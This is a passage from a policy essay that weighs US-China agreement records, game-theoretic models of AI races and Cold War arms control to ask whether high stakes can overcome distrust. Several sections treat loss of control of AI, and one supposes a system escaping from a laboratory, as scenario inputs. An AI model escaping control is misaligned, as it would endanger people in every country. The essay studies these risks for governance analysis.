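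A dispute about one subject can spread to another. In April 2001 China warned that American arms sales to Taiwan could damage Chinese cooperation on weapons exports, although the two subjects had no technical connection.

### Soybeans and rare earths

China fell short of its commitments in the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, even though trade agreements should be easier to verify because customs officers count what crosses a border. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent of that total, according to Peterson Institute for International Economics figures reported in The Jakarta Post's *China didn’t buy any of $200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (2022). This was less than it would have bought at 2017 levels, so it bought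 none of the extra $200 billion.

In FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal*, Chad Bown, who did the count, blames the shortfall on both the pandemic and the targets. In 2026 he called the commitments "completely unrealistic" in Semafor's *Failed 2019 US-Beijing trade deal holds lessons for summit*. If he is right, Phase One provides little evidence about Chinese good faith, because even a government that meant to comply would have struggled. It does provide some evidence about American enforcement, because the United States could impose tariffs after a breach and did not do so over the missing purchases.

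In 2025 the two governments made a series of truces in a new trade war. In Geneva in May, they agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days. Within three weeks Trump said China had violated the deal, while China accused the United States of breaking it with new chip restrictions. The truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan that October has lasted longer. China agreed to let rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, flow to American buyers again. The White House announced that China would buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of the year and 25 million tonnes a year for the next three. Westcott reported in *China's purchases of US soybeans stall despite trade truce* that two weeks later, traders saw the buying stall and China had not confirmed the numbers.

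American officials have given very different accounts of whether China kept the deal. In December 2025 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the commitments were concrete and easy to monitor and that China was complying, according to TAG24's *Trump's trade rep says China is complying with demands amid tariff tensions*. By July 2026 Greer's staff were privately saying China was not keeping the deal as they understood it, but the administration kept quiet for fear of restarting the trade war or losing Xi's visit, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump's Aides See China Cheating On Trade, But Shun Reprisal*. China rejected the charge and said American restrictions on Chinese companies violated the truce.

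In November, Bessent and Greer complained openly, telling He Lifeng that China must deliver the farm purchases and minerals it had promised. He Lifeng raised serious concerns about new American restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*. China had also made further farm purchases conditional on both sides carrying out a planned round of tariff cuts, as The Business Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reported, and they had not finalised the plan.

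The truce survives without trust because each side can retaliate quickly, but the threat of retaliation discouraged the Americans from objecting when they thought China was cheating.

### Phones that nobody answered

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. The two governments had agreed to a presidential hotline three years earlier and had signed an accord on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air, but neither helped much. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk, and diplomats ended the crisis with a carefully worded letter of regret.

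The United States and China added a direct line between their defence ministries in 2008. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to use it in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Chinese ministry refused the call, explaining afterwards that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for one. American officials think such a line matters most in a crisis, but their Chinese counterparts seem to have treated answering as a concession to a government that had just wronged them.

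China has treated regular talks in much the same way. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime and illegal migration. Climate talks resumed within months, but the military talks took more than a year to resume.

Talks about nuclear weapons fared no better. In November 2023 the two governments held their first official discussion of nuclear arms control in about five years, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. They have not clearly resumed. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he and Xi had "a very good understanding" about denuclearisation, but the Chinese foreign minister's account did not mention nuclear arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control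 in China* (2026). In November the State Department's account of a call between the foreign ministers also mentioned denuclearisation, and VOA noted that China's account again did not.

All of these talks dealt with serious issues. China may even choose important talks to suspend, because cancelling a meeting that Washington doesn't care about would send no message. If so, raising the stakes for the United States alone gives China more reason to suspend a dialogue.

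### Agreements that mostly held

The successes get much less attention. In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control all variants of fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths, as a single class. Until then, Chinese chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell the result legally. China kept its promise, and the new rule took effect in May 2019. Direct shipments of fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply, but the promise was narrow and solved less of the problem than the United States had hoped. Traffickers began sending the raw ingredients to Mexico, where cartels made the drug, and Americans kept dying from it.

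When China suspended cooperation on drugs in 2022, it left the fentanyl rule in place. A law can stay in force without meetings, but officials have to keep talking to share information about traffickers. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China again promised more cooperation on drug control, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

The two countries have also worked together to remove bomb-grade uranium from small research reactors that China had sold abroad. American and Chinese specialists, working with the International Atomic Energy Agency, redesigned the reactors to run on fuel that cannot be used in a bomb and sent the old fuel back to China. They converted Ghana's reactor in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018, during the trade war. China gave up nothing it needed, both countries wanted to keep the uranium from terrorists, and the inspectors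 could count the fuel.

The agreement to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), potent greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, is the most demanding of the successes. Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work on reducing HFCs, and in 2016 nearly every country adopted a timetable for doing so in Kigali, Rwanda. China accepted it in 2021 and must cut its HFC use by 80 percent by 2045. The United States ratified it in 2022, though the second Trump administration has since proposed relaxing some deadlines for American companies.

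China has reasons to stay in the HFC agreement beyond its promise to Obama. Substitutes exist, an international fund helps developing countries pay for them, and from 2033 members may not trade HFCs with countries outside the agreement. Scientists can also measure gases in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11, an older gas banned under the same treaty, were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The treaty survived even though China had broken the ban or failed to enforce it.

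### How the Lima statement came about

The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the only one of these agreements about AI. Jake Sullivan raised the idea publicly in June 2023 as a possible requirement for "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment", according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Some people expected quick success at the Woodside summit that November. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted a prediction that "even the craziest dictator" could agree.

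China did not agree. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggested shortly afterwards that the United States may have weakened its position by promising, on its own, to keep humans in control, which left it with nothing new to offer China in return. The article also mentions "reactive devaluation", the habit of thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it. The United States had just removed similar language from a declaration on military AI because other countries were also reluctant to accept it.

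At Woodside, Biden and Xi left the matter to Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reported that in May 2024 an American arms control official publicly asked China and Russia to match the American promise of human control. In September, at a conference in Seoul, China declined to endorse a text that included human control of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* described this as part of a habit of avoiding official statements on the subject. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted the principle of human control.

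Officials had been preparing that meeting since Sullivan went to Beijing in late August, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on the President’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), so China may have been discussing the statement in private while refusing the one in Seoul. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed, he would say only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one, according to the *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Sullivan has since written that the agreement took more than a year to negotiate, though he told PBS it took nearly a year.

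The Lima statement was narrower than the American promise of 2022. The earlier promise of human control covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions only "human control over the decision". A fully automatic system that interpreted radar signals and told a leader that missiles were coming would break the 2022 promise but not the Lima statement. The Los Angeles Times described Lima as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is far more than the two presidents said.

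By the time China agreed to it, the statement required very little. Xi gave up nothing he was likely to want, because a machine that could launch China's missiles would take that power from him. Sullivan himself said that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing the decision to launch to AI. He valued the statement largely as proof that agreement was possible, and Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) takes the same view.

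The negotiation also continued despite a quarrel that had stopped the official nuclear talks four months earlier. China was still snubbing the American defence secretary over Taiwan around the time of the summit, according to CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung*. Perhaps a private conversation between two trusted advisers was easier to continue than a formal dialogue because cancelling it would not have made a public point.

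China included the words on human control in its own account of the meeting, but it has not done the same for the broader understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen. There is no known breach, but nobody outside the two governments could easily detect one.

### What separates the failures from the successes

In the table, stakes means how much harm could follow if the agreement failed. The ratings are rough judgements.

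| Agreement | Stakes | Ease of checking | Cost of keeping it | Exposure to unrelated quarrels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sales to Taiwan, 1982 | Very high | Easy, but the condition is disputed | High for the US | Low | Disputed since 1992 |
| Missile exports, 1991–2000 | High | Moderate | Moderate | High | Repeated breaches, fewer exports |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Moderate | Hard | Moderate | Moderate | Partly kept, then disputed |
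| South China Sea, 2015 | High | Easy | High for China | Low | Broken |
| Phase One purchases, 2020 | Moderate | Easy | High | High | Missed by 43 percent |
| Busan truce, 2025 | High | Mostly easy | Mixed | High | In force, disputed |
| Crisis lines | Very high | Easy | Low | High | Unused when needed |
| Military and nuclear talks | Very high | Easy | Low | High | Suspended repeatedly |
| Fentanyl rule, 2019 | High for the US | Moderate | Low | Low | Kept, with limited effect |
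| Reactor conversions | Moderate | Easy | Low | Low | Kept |
| HFC phase-down | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, spread over decades | Low | Kept so far |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Very high, but remote | Hard | Very low | Moderate | No known breach |

Low stakes don't explain the failures well. China left a crisis line unanswered, even though such lines exist to prevent war between nuclear powers. Yet the two countries quietly finished converting Nigeria's reactor during a trade war. In the disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea, the high stakes gave a government a strong reason to break its word.

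How much a government must give up to keep a promise better explains whether it complies. The Busan truce allows a useful comparison because the same two governments made several promises in one bargain. China already imports about 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year, so buying a quarter of them from American farmers requires little sacrifice. Its control of rare earths is its strongest leverage in the trade war. By late November 2026 it was on track to meet its soybean pledge for the year, but its shipments of rare earths remained far below earlier levels, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because China had also made only a fraction of the other promised farm purchases, which would have required little sacrifice too, but it was withholding those to get tariff cuts.

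Phones went unanswered and talks were suspended because of unrelated disputes, usually over Taiwan, even though keeping them going required little of either side. Agreements did better when they didn't need officials to keep meeting, which is why the fentanyl rule outlasted the cooperation on drugs. An incident channel for AI would have the same weakness as the older crisis lines, since it could go unanswered during an unrelated dispute.

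How easily an agreement can be checked matters less than one might expect. Everyone could see the missiles in the South China Sea and the shortfall in Phase One purchases, but little happened in response. Checking seems to help when someone acts on the result, as China did over CFC-11, so verification of an AI agreement would need consequences attached to it.

People who argue that high stakes can bring cooperation can fairly object that almost none of these agreements had the kind of stakes they mean, where each government fears disaster at home if the agreement fails. Fentanyl killed mainly Americans, and China had little to fear from its own islands. The record therefore can't show how the two governments would behave if both feared the same disaster. But it does make it hard to argue that the earlier agreements failed only because their subjects were unimportant.

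Even that conclusion calls for caution, because these twelve cases are not a random sample. Negotiators remember the agreements that embarrassed them, while few people outside the field have heard of the reactors. Anyone who already knows that a government broke a promise will also be inclined to judge that promise burdensome to keep. The hardest bargains are missing because the two governments never made them. Russia has agreements with both the United States and China to give notice of missile test launches, but as of 2023 the United States and China had no such agreement with each other. They have also never signed a bilateral treaty limiting their own weapons, so there is no record of whether either would comply with one.

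## How higher stakes change the incentive to cooperate

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test whether higher stakes encourage cooperation, which the US-China record cannot. It distinguishes dangers that would make a government more willing to hold back from those that would make it race harder. People who call the stakes in AI high usually mean both kinds of danger.

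### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Suppose each government chooses between restraint (limiting its own AI development) and racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing beats a rival that holds back and avoids losing to one that races. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. Promises don't help, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other would keep its promise.

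In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best but will race if it expects the other to. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal and lets the stag escape. Nobody wants to leave, but each will if he thinks another is about to, and a hunter who says he doubts the others makes them doubt him.

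Jervis thinks cooperation is harder for governments than for the hunters. Governments cannot bind their successors, so a country that is content today may become ambitious later. They also face the security dilemma, in which the steps a country takes to protect itself make others less safe. AI creates the same dilemma, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help its owner repair its own networks or break into a rival's.

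The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual restraint to cheating. Trust in this sense is always mistaken in a prisoner's dilemma and justified in an assurance game. Even when justified, it may not be enough, because Chinese leaders might prefer mutual restraint and still race if they expect the Americans to. An American president therefore has to estimate how likely China is to hold back, which depends on both what Chinese leaders want and what they think the United States will do.

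### The trust threshold

The trust threshold is the lowest probability of the other side's restraint at which restraint is the better choice. It depends on four payoffs to the government that is deciding:

- R, if both sides hold back
- T, if it races and the other holds back
- P, if both race
- S, if it holds back and the other races

Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. On average, restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when p(R − T) is no smaller than (1 − p)(P − S), which rearranges to:

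p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

R − T is what a government loses by cheating a partner that keeps its word. P − S is what it loses by keeping its word to a partner that cheats. The formula applies when both differences are positive, as they are in an assurance game.

If R is 10, T is 7, P is 2 and S is −20, the threshold is 22/25, or 0.88, so the government should hold back only if it is at least 88 percent sure that the other side will too. The table shows what happens when the stakes rise in different ways.

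| Change | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 7 | 2 | −20 | 0.88 |
| Every payoff is ten times larger | 100 | 70 | 20 | −200 | 0.88 |
| Racing endangers the racer | 10 | 0 | −15 | −20 | 0.33 |
| Early detection limits the loss from cheating | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| The loss from cheating is far worse | 10 | 7 | 2 | −100 | 0.97 |
| Winning takes all | 10 | 20 | 2 | −20 | No level of trust is enough |

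The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can say how many points a lost race is worth. But the example shows that high stakes do not in themselves favour an agreement. Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change whether cooperating is the better choice, because the ten cancels out. The effect of higher stakes depends on which payoff they change.

Kokotajlo's argument about loss of control lowers T and P, because it implies that racing is dangerous for whoever does it. An American negotiator who fears that China would cheat and win is thinking of a very low S. An official who says that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world is describing a high T and probably a low S. All three can truthfully say that the stakes have never been higher, but only Kokotajlo's argument gives a reason to hold back.

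The row in which racing endangers the racer somewhat overstates the support for his argument. It leaves S at −20, although an AI system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans too. If a lone racer puts its rival in as much danger as itself, the 7 points that the danger took off T should also come off S, which becomes −27. The threshold is then 12/22, or about 0.55. That is still well below 0.88, but a danger shared by everyone encourages cooperation less than one that falls only on those who race.

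A bad enough disaster can also turn the game into Chicken. Jervis points out that this is the game when mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides but each still hopes to exploit the other. With T at 20, P at −30 and S still at −20, a government should now hold back only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to race. It would give way to a determined rival and race against a hesitant one, so each side has a reason to look reckless, for instance by refusing to discuss limits. Fear of a shared disaster could therefore lead to brinkmanship if winning still looked valuable enough.

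### Is racing dangerous for the winner?

Theorists who have applied these games to AI disagree mainly about how good winning would be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks.) The paper measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. On that measure, a country that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure, so both cut their safety work to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the measure, which leaves out any harm a country might suffer from its own AI. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one.

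People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if this is true, the dangers of a pre-emptive attack, loss of control and a coup at home, which Kokotajlo also names, would all be severe. On this view, the prospect of a decisive advantage makes T low, though others think it makes T high, and the race is an assurance game.

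Katzke and Futerman give each side a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one side cheats, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Under those payoffs, the trust threshold, meaning the lowest probability of the other side cooperating at which cooperation is worthwhile, is 1/9, or 0.11. A government could therefore cooperate even if it thought the other side would probably cheat. The threshold is so low because a victim of cheating ends up only one point worse off than in a mutual race. That small loss fits poorly with a decisive military advantage, and with Katzke and Futerman's own view that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If the victim's payoff were −20 instead of 0, the threshold would be 0.72.

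They also claim that the threshold falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual racing widens. This is true if the payoffs for cheating and being cheated stay the same. If the danger also makes being cheated much worse, the threshold can rise.

An example elsewhere in their paper is less encouraging. In it, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider those two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. They should hold back only if they are more than 90 percent sure that China will hold back too. If the risks of war and of a coup at home raised the danger of building it to 30 percent, 70 percent confidence would be enough. Two leaders who feared the same outcomes could therefore make opposite choices because they disagreed about the odds.

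*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also describes an assurance game. They think racing has substantial risks even for the winner, so they give a lone racer 3, less than the 5 it would get from mutual restraint. The country left behind gets 0. They rank mutual racing between 0 and 3, so the threshold is at most 0.6.

Leaders who dismiss loss of control might still fear a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, which would lower P.

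A government could also race into a disaster by approving one new model at a time. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players also earn more per round than two safe ones, and game theorists call this combination deadlock. But the risk of losing everything builds up over the rounds. Across the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the total risk passes about 13 percent, both would do better to be safe, even though unsafe development still earns more in each round.

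### Leaders and followers

An early formal model of an AI race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, showed how competition can lead developers to skimp on safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends that model to two countries that must each decide whether to race or pause. In the extended model, racing makes a country more likely to win, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Roussel and colleagues derive that figure from surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

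In the model, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes all, and the catastrophe is worth −C, where C has no upper limit. When C is small, both countries race. When it is larger, they are in an assurance game, and when it is larger still, each pauses whatever the other does. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the model's formulas give an assurance game from a C of about 1.6 and a pause regardless of the other country from about 8.9. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, those thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

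This is the best theoretical support for the claim that high stakes can overcome distrust, because governments that think a catastrophe would be bad enough don't need to trust each other. But C has to rise relative to the value of winning, and it might not change if leaders came to believe that superintelligence was both more dangerous and more rewarding.

A mutual pause is harder to reach when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. The leader will join a mutual pause at almost any C above zero, but the follower will join only when C reaches about 3.1, roughly twice the figure for equals. With a 95 percent chance of winning, the leader pauses even if the follower races, and the follower still races until C is about 3.9. The follower is more reluctant because a pause in this model is temporary and leaves the leader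 ahead, so agreeing to one means accepting probable defeat.

McGuire expects a wider American lead to make China more willing to accept limits, but in this model it makes China harder to persuade. The title of the 2026 experiment, which states that falling behind drives unsafe development, suggests the same. McGuire could fairly answer that the model leaves out the part of his plan in which superior American AI catches any cheating. A deal that improved the follower's chances, like the enforced tie in Plan A, should make the follower easier to persuade.

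Roussel and colleagues argue that governments already see loss of control as more damaging than they used to. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023, and little of it concerns Chinese leaders. They also assume that both countries know the value of C, but each government would act on its own estimate and have to guess the other's.

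### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals' progress can lead teams to take more risks. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so learning that the race is close mainly gives it a reason to cut corners. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. Roussel and colleagues cite both groups for the finding that racing is most tempting when rivals are nearly level.

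Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about secrecy by letting rivals respond to each other. They model two companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and whichever they both expect will continue. If it is high, racing will not continue even if both expect it.

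For two equal companies, keeping development in pace with safety research is better than racing when the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds the extra yearly profit growth it would bring. Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of development, and profits would grow by 20 percent a year at full speed. Keeping pace would cut that growth to 10 percent, so it is worthwhile if racing carries a risk above 10 percent a year. A lower risk would be enough if the companies also cared about the rest of the world, and not only their own lost profits.

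Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer it can hide, the more it gains by cheating. Companies in this model can speed up as soon as they see a rival do so, whereas Armstrong's teams could do nothing useful with what they learned. Information about a rival's AI helps governments cooperate if they get it early enough to respond.

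### Agreeing on terms

Governments that prefer mutual restraint still have to agree on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into a bargaining phase and an enforcement phase. Once a deal is in force, each side can gain by cheating until the other notices and ends the deal. The longest delay in detection that the deal can survive is:

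ln((a + c) / (a − z)) / r

Here z is the yearly value of the deal to a government, a is what it gets each year while cheating, and c is its yearly loss once cooperation ends. The discount rate, r, measures how much less the government values next year than this year. If z is 0.5, a is 2, c is 1 and r is 10 percent, the deal can survive a delay of nearly seven years. If a is 10 instead, it can survive a delay of only about eighteen months. Multiplying z, a and c by the same number changes neither the maximum delay nor the trust threshold.

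A government that cares more about the future has a lower discount rate (r), which makes a deal easier to enforce but harder to negotiate, because better terms are worth more to a government that expects to live with them for a long time. Fearon models the talks as a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. In one of his examples, the expected delay is one year if the sides discount the future by 10 percent annually, and two years if they discount it by 5 percent.

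Higher stakes could shorten or lengthen the talks. The two sides settle sooner if going without an agreement hurts them more, but they hold out longer if more depends on which terms they agree on. Both effects would probably apply to talks on an AI slowdown, because racing would be dangerous and the terms could decide which country was stronger for decades. Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. That counts against Plan A's unequal division of compute, unless China would lose much more than the United States if the deal collapsed.

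The formula also assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater. If a country could build superintelligence in secret and use it to dominate its rival, the rival would be too late to punish it by ending the agreement. Caring about the future would then give a government little reason to comply.

Fearon expects governments that consider a deal unenforceable to avoid serious bargaining. They may instead make vague agreements for political reasons, discuss how to make monitoring possible, or not negotiate at all. The AI talks since 2023 mostly fit the first of these. Fearon adds that if the difficulty of monitoring is all that prevents a very valuable deal, leaders should be unhappy about it and looking for better methods. The published plans for the US-China dialogue cover incidents and model testing, but not ways to verify compliance with a limit on AI development.

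### Easy promises and hard ones

Agreements that need little enforcement can give a misleading impression of what governments will accept. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. They compare judging cooperation by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

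They call an agreement deep if it requires a government to do something very different from what it would have done anyway. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts them by 5 percent holds if the victim of a violation retaliates for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and for cuts of more than about 37 percent, even permanent retaliation can't prevent cheating.

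This helps explain why China kept its promises on fentanyl and research reactors. Downs and colleagues even considered the original Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases shallow, because countries made most of the emissions cuts before ratifying it. The treaty's later timetable for HFCs is deeper, and its trade restrictions help enforce it. The Lima statement is shallow, so it is poor evidence that either government would stop building its best models.

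### Showing good faith

A government can sometimes raise the other side's trust by taking a risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that such signals can work if trustworthy governments are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. A risk-free step is not evidence of trustworthiness, because a government that planned to cheat would take it too. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model of the security dilemma in laboratory experiments and reported strong support, though the stakes in a laboratory are far lower than a country's survival.

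High stakes make good faith harder to show. The more a government could gain by cheating, the more reason it has to feign sincerity, so an honest government has to give up more to distinguish itself. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh the stakes when a state's survival depends on the outcome, and they place their hopes in verification instead.

Jervis suggests dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Friedman's gradual approach to AI follows the same logic. This works as long as no single step is decisive. If the last few months of development could settle the race, a government might keep every small promise to win trust, then break one when doing so would matter most.

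Jervis also observes that a country that could withstand being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. Because the United States is ahead, it has more room to make the first move, as Kokotajlo now recommends. China has no such lead, so it would need to show good faith in a way that didn't put it further behind, perhaps by letting American inspectors into a data centre.

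## Whether fear of nuclear war produced US-Soviet agreements

Both sides of the debate over AI agreements cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of arms control agreements despite their deep distrust. People who hope for a deal take this as proof that enemies can cooperate if they are frightened enough. McGuire, who is less hopeful, writes that American and Soviet nuclear talks "produced zero substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis" of October 1962, and that the two countries then signed two agreements in 1963. He thinks the crisis gave leaders on both sides a strong sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe. Chinese leaders never had such an experience, and he thinks this is partly why they distrust arms control.

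### Agreements before the crisis

McGuire's claim is nearly true of treaties about nuclear weapons, but it leaves out the Antarctic Treaty of December 1959. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries agreed to keep Antarctica free of military activity and nuclear explosions, and any of them could send observers anywhere on the continent at any time. According to the Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (2019), the American government wanted the treaty partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would put nuclear weapons there. Time's *Disarming the Penguins* reported that the negotiations took only seven weeks, partly because neither superpower claimed any of the territory. The Soviet government had nothing to hide in Antarctica, so the treaty is poor evidence of what inspections it would have accepted at home.

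Both countries cared a great deal about the nuclear weapons they stopped testing from November 1958 to September 1961. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the pause to public fear of radioactive fallout, which grew after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. President Dwight Eisenhower complained that year that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing. Scientists from both sides then met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

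The pause lasted almost three years without inspectors or a treaty. By the spring of 1960 negotiators had agreed on the outline of a ban on all but small underground tests, and left two questions for a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement disappeared. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. Its negotiator explained that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that his country could not let it keep that advantage.

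Two other crises had damaged the test ban talks before the Cuban crisis helped them. The talks had begun because of a slower and more visible harm, which frightened people in many countries and embarrassed both governments.

### The Baruch Plan

High stakes were not enough to produce an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He told the delegates they had to choose between "World Peace or World Destruction" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different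 plan.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and other raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end, with no date | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment for cheating | Swift international punishment | Whatever each country's own laws provide |
| Security Council veto | None in atomic matters | Kept |

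The commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan could go no further.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about AI, and conclude that the plan failed for so many reasons that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. One reason was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed at the time that the Soviet Union could bargain only with two pieces of information the Americans lacked: how far its atomic research had advanced and how much uranium it had. The plan required it to disclose both first, after which the United States could still withdraw and keep its bombs.

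Inspection itself also posed risks for the Soviets. A search thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet atomic programme. It would also have brought in foreigners, whom the Soviet ruler, Joseph Stalin, wanted to keep out.

The Americans were in no hurry to improve their offer because they thought they would stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union lacked both the precision industry and the good uranium needed for a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. Until then, the American government also relied on its monopoly to deter the Soviet army in Europe, since it had sent most of its own soldiers home. According to a history on the website of OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, this was why the United States would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

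Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Carnegie Endowment (2005) doubts that he would have accepted any plan that might lock in the American lead. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Telegrams between the two men show that they took great care over the Soviet position at the UN, but the historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, warns against concluding that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

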